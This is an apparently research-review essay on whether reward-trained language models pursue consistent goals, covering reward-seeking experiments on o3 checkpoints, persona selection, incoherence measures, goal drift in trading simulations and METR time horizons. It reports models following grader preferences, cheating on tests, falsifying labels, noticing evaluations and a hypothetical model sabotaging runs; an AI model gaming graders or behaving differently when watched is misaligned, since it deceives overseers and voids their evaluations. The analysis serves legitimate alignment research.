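Reward-hacking and reward-seeking are different. A model might have learned to mark every difficult test as one to skip, a narrow habit that exploits the scoring without reasoning about it and that a lookup table could implement. A reward-seeker may do honest work if it predicts that its grader will be hard to fool. The rise from 33 to 86 points helps distinguish the two because the features tested were coding style choices, and a habit of skipping tests would not make a model switch between comprehensions and loops according to whichever the grader scores higher.

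As a further check, they fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b to be sycophantic, one toward each of the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's gaps favored the authority it was trained to please.

### What the grader gap leaves open

Højmark and colleagues conclude from the flat gaps between other authorities that the change was specific to the grader, but a general increase in how often the model acts on the documents could produce the same pattern. Suppose the documents affect a fraction d of a model's outputs, and a share w of the affected outputs side with the grader. The gap is then d(2w − 1). If w stays at 0.75 while d rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the gap grows from 10 to 40 points, although the model's preference for the grader has not changed. For two other authorities that the model treats equally, the corresponding share is 0.5 and the gap is zero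 at any value of d. The model might therefore have leaned toward the grader from the start and only become better at acting on what it has read. Either way, the late model follows the grader more, but only a rise in w would mean that training had strengthened its preference for the grader over other authorities.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that reward-seeking increased over the o3 run on only some of the coding and alignment tasks. The comparison follows a single run, and nobody varied the number of environments, so the increase does not test the prediction about diversity. It also does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, because these checkpoints had no safety training.

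It is also unclear why such a model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as a reward-seeker whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. Both kinds would follow the grader in these experiments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists other possible goals. A classic reward-seeker aims for a high reward in the current episode, but a model might instead aim to have each individual action reinforced, or aim to be deployed, whatever its reward.

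A model that seeks reward one episode at a time has the same goal on every prompt, but it does not pursue a single project across prompts. Similarly, a student may want full marks in every exam, but what she does in the history exam is not meant to help her in chemistry. A model whose goal is deployment, however, would have a reason to act in one episode in ways that serve that goal in the next.

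In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, its author adds that a reward-seeker may behave very badly in a new situation, or may behave well by working out what a good grader would reward and doing that.

Most evidence about current models concerns awareness of the grader, which is a weaker property. Højmark and colleagues report that an internal monitor detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected its behavior. Awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra also mentioned that it might be in an evaluation.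 Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### One character instead of one goal

The model might also play the same character across prompts. On the persona selection view, a language model is like an author or actor, and its main role is the assistant selected by later training. Marks and colleagues argue that this explains how behavior spreads between tasks, because learning on one prompt changes the model's representation of the character, which appears on every prompt.

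This can produce consistency across contexts without a goal that spans them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to an honest assistant and 10% to an unscrupulous one. On a certain programming task, the honest assistant cheats 2% of the time and the unscrupulous one 50%. If training rewards only outputs that cheat, it has the same effect as conditioning on cheating, and the probability of the unscrupulous assistant rises to

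(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.74

Suppose someone now asks the model to fill in an expense claim, a task it never did in training. If the unscrupulous assistant pads such claims 40% of the time and the honest one 1%, the chance of a padded claim has risen from 5% to 30%. The padding and the cheating come from the same kind of character, but the padding does not serve the cheating, and neither has to serve a further goal.

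This is how Marks and colleagues explain why training a model to cheat on coding tasks also changes its behavior elsewhere. Their account implies that such effects should shrink if the training prompts ask for the shortcut, since taking a shortcut on request is weak evidence about someone's character. A reward-seeking pattern should respond differently, because if the shortcut still earns the reward, asking for it would not obviously stop training from reinforcing attention to the grader.

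The two accounts also differ about the o3 experiments, at least at first sight. An honest character should keep its promise whatever the grader rewards, and a dishonest one should break it either way. But the late checkpoint's behavior reversed with its belief about what the grader rewarded. It was consistent only in following the preference it attributed to the grader, which is evidence against a character with fixed traits such as honesty or dishonesty.

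But some characters take their standards from whoever is judging them. Pretraining text includes many exam candidates, contestants and employees under review, and training may have selected a character like these. Marks and colleagues' view could then be consistent with the whole o3 result, with reward-seeking as the character's main motive. The sycophantic copies of gpt-oss-120b give this reading some support. Højmark and colleagues made them with supervised fine-tuning, so likelihood training alone was enough to produce a model that follows the grader. A large grader gap therefore does not prove that reward training, or the narrowing that comes with it, was the cause.

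The starting point also matters on both accounts. In the toy model, a pattern that is common at the start needs fewer environments to become dominant, and in the Bayesian example, a character with a higher starting probability needs less evidence. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines this dependence with a different toy model, and one of its main themes is that patterns that start out stronger gain more. If that is right, what developers teach a model before reward training may decide which common pattern later training strengthens.

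Extending the experiment could help distinguish a goal from a role. The documents would describe the grader's preferences as before but add that nobody grades a certain kind of task. On such a task, a model that pursues reward has nothing to gain by following the grader's preferences, so its grader gap should disappear. A character that has adopted the grader's taste as its idea of good work would keep writing comprehensions.

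## How consistent reward-trained models are over repeated attempts

If reward training commits a model to a goal other than the right answer, the model should miss that answer in a similar way each time, whereas an unreliable model should miss it in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* to study reasoning models from 2025. They concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

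### Bias, variance and incoherence

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual answers differ from that average. Together they make up the error:

error = bias² + variance

Statisticians usually apply this formula to many models trained on different data, but Hägele and colleagues apply it to repeated answers from one fixed model. They define incoherence as the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means it has no systematic error.

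Their main version uses KL divergence. Let y be a distribution that puts all its probability on the correct answer, f the model's distribution over answers in one sample, and f̄ a geometric average of those distributions, rescaled to add up to one. Then

average of KL(y‖f) = KL(y‖f̄) + average of KL(f̄‖f)

The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. A version based on squared distances, the Brier score, gave similar results and is easier to calculate by hand.

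Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. If a model picks option i with probability pᵢ, its error is 2(1 − p_A), its variance is 1 − Σ pᵢ², and its squared bias is the error minus the variance.

| Model | Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | A 10%, B 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Later, scattered mistakes | A 70%, B, C and D 10% each | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
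| Later, one mistake | A 70%, B 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |

Both later models are wrong a third as often as the earlier one, but their incoherence is far higher. The study's measure of incoherence covers only how consistent a model's errors are between samples, not how many errors it makes or whether the steps of a single attempt fit together. Critics objected that this is not what people ordinarily mean by incoherence, since a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. A coauthor of the study agreed that such a program would count as coherent and that the word had caused confusion.

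Another problem is that incoherence can be high even when a model's failures are all identical, as in the last row of the table, where it is 70%. If a model makes only one kind of mistake, with probability e, its incoherence by the Brier score is 1 − e. A model that sabotaged one run in a hundred, always in the same way, would have an incoherence of 99%.

One critic asked why a powerful model whose variance is much larger than its bias should reassure anyone about safety. The coauthor replied that such a model's bad behavior would at least not be consistent across copies or over time, unless training had directly rewarded a wrong goal. That is true if the model's errors are scattered, but high incoherence does not show that they are.

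### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they used ten sets of example questions in the prompt and drew three samples with each. For SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed. Two different repairs that pass the same tests count as the same outcome, so a model can repair a problem in different ways and still count as consistent.

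Hägele and colleagues also used questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. Sonnet 4's answers to one question about being disconnected switched between the two options in almost every sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest. Even so, a model with a settled aim of staying switched on would probably answer more consistently, unless it was hiding that aim.

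On all four kinds of task, models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. This could be because models reason longer about harder questions and make more varied mistakes on them. A comparison of attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were about as accurate as those with less, but considerably more incoherent.

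One critic objected that the questions themselves could produce this result. A short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two of the options, while a long one can reach any of them. In that case, the difference would be weak evidence about the models.

The effect of reasoning budgets also suggests that length itself does not cause incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues let the models reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. An agent can seldom average its actions in this way, since actions such as sending an email cannot be averaged.

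### Larger models

In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their errors also became less incoherent on the easiest questions, but on the hardest, incoherence stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend. Bias fell at a similar rate at every level, while variance fell more slowly on hard questions and so made up a larger share of the remaining error.

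Critics complained that the paper's abstract emphasizes cases where larger models were more incoherent. In a summary revised after the criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which fits the results better.

Some of their evidence about size comes from a survey of eleven people. Five ranked 60 entities, including animals, AI models and organizations, by intelligence, and the other six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. The impressions of so few people are weak evidence about what training does.

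Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks learned from 20,000 of the optimizer's paths, then produced 2,048 steps of their own from new starting points. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

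But these networks were trained only by likelihood, which gave them little practice at recovering from their own errors. So the experiment does not show that a reward-trained optimizer would have the same problem.

### The missing comparison

*The Hot Mess of AI* does not compare incoherence before and after reward training. It includes base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3 but compares only their accuracy, which rose faster with model size in the reasoning versions. The researchers read the base and instruction-tuned versions' answers from the models' probabilities without generating text, so there were no repeated attempts to compare.

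A proper comparison would sample the model with and without reward training in the same way on the same questions. It would also need to match questions by error rate, because incoherence tends to rise as errors become rarer. If reward training made errors more scattered at the same error rate, that would be evidence against the view that the trained model settles on a particular wrong answer in those tasks.

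Lower incoherence would be harder to interpret. If a trained model always solves the same six problems out of ten and always gives a fixed wrong answer to each of the other four, its incoherence is zero. But one wrong answer may come from a misread diagram and another from a popular misconception. Training that narrows the model's answers to each problem is enough to produce this result. To find a goal, researchers would have to check whether the failures on different problems serve the same end.

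Anyone measuring consistency would also need to know what the model believed in each run. In the experiments on reward-seeking, the late o3 checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed one thing about its grader and usually kept it when it believed the opposite. If keeping the promise counts as correct, the checkpoint's incoherence is 20% when the two beliefs count as separate questions and 52% when the runs are pooled. Pooling can therefore make behavior that serves a single goal look random.

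Another commenter objected that incoherence combines several kinds of failure:

- The model loses track of something it read earlier. Repeating the information just before the decision should prevent this.
- The model never looks for information that it needs. Giving it an explicit way to ask for more should help.
- The model has the information and still makes a bad choice.

Only the last of these is a failure of values. The commenter expected the first to become more common as tasks get longer, which would explain why incoherence rises with length. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) divides the first into "commitment drift", where the goal is missing from later contexts, and "binding drift", where the goal is still there but the model loses the connection between it and the object it concerns.

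### Holding to an assigned goal

Answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of whether a model keeps to a goal over a long run. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this by having models manage an investment fund in a simulation. They prompted the model either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, and every stock was good for one goal and bad for the other. They then used emails and news articles to pressure the model to adopt the opposite goal, without directly instructing it to.

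The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that the model invests in line with its goal falls below the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Scores after 30 rounds of trading ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the prompt only stated the goal of maximizing profits. A prompt that told the model to ignore everything except its goal reduced drift sharply.

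A model can resist this kind of pressure by repeating its earlier trades, so Arike and colleagues added a test that required the model to change its behavior. The model first pursued profits for up to 64 rounds as a temporary step, then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but when it was under pressure after the longest first phase, it often failed to sell the ones it already held.

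Further experiments suggested that the model's own past actions were the main cause of the drift. Filling the first phase with a repeated token instead of trades caused little drift, so distance from the prompt was not the main problem. When the researchers cleared the record of past trades but kept the portfolio intact, the model no longer drifted more after longer first phases. But when they replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies, because the model tended to continue the pattern. Most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call its results only suggestive.

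The models in that study date from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the study with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 rounds of pressure, all the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted from profits toward low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

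Models that reasoned before acting resisted inherited drift better than those that did not. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reward training, because the standard models had probably received some too, and writing out the goal before each trade could help by itself. Even with reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, although the prompt told them to use the entire budget.

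The environment mattered too. When Menon and colleagues had the models order patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio.

Very long runs can also fail suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but in some runs every model fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's context filling up. A model stuck in a loop behaves very consistently from step to step but no longer works toward its goal.

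### Tasks that take people 27 hours

Despite these failures, models now complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. METR estimates the expert's time for each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from it (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

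The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 their horizon had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

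A newer model can have a longer horizon and still be more incoherent, because it can fail less often on tasks of every length while a larger share of its remaining failures comes from variance, as in the example with four options. The horizon does not show how failures are distributed. A model could reach a 50% success rate by always solving half of the tasks and never the others, which gives an incoherence of zero, or by solving each task half the time, which gives an incoherence of 50%.

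Success on such long tasks is some evidence of sustained goal pursuit. Small deviations add up over many steps, so a model that succeeds is either extremely reliable or able to correct itself. A fixed sequence of actions would also seldom work on an unfamiliar software project, where commands fail for reasons the model could not have known in advance and it has to try something else to finish.

However, the 27 hours measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the model keeps to a goal. A person might spend most of that time learning an unfamiliar programming language that the model can already use. On checkable tasks, the model may also be able to run tests as it works, and each failed test shows what remains to be done. The model may therefore keep to the goal more reliably with the tests than it could without them.

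Models perform worse without such checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results could reflect poor judgment rather than a failure to keep to the goal, so they do not show how much the models' persistence depends on feedback.

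Even when a model pursues a goal consistently for a long time, it may also be unclear whether the model would keep that goal if the prompt changed. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 rounds, then edited the original prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT models, which had kept to their assigned goal most reliably, switched to the new one immediately. They had been following the instruction and had no lasting commitment to profits.

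Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profits after the edit, but it had pursued low emissions after taking over from GPT-4o mini, even though it was prompted to pursue profits. In both cases it continued the behavior already in the transcript, so its pursuit of profits after the edit may not reflect a commitment to them.
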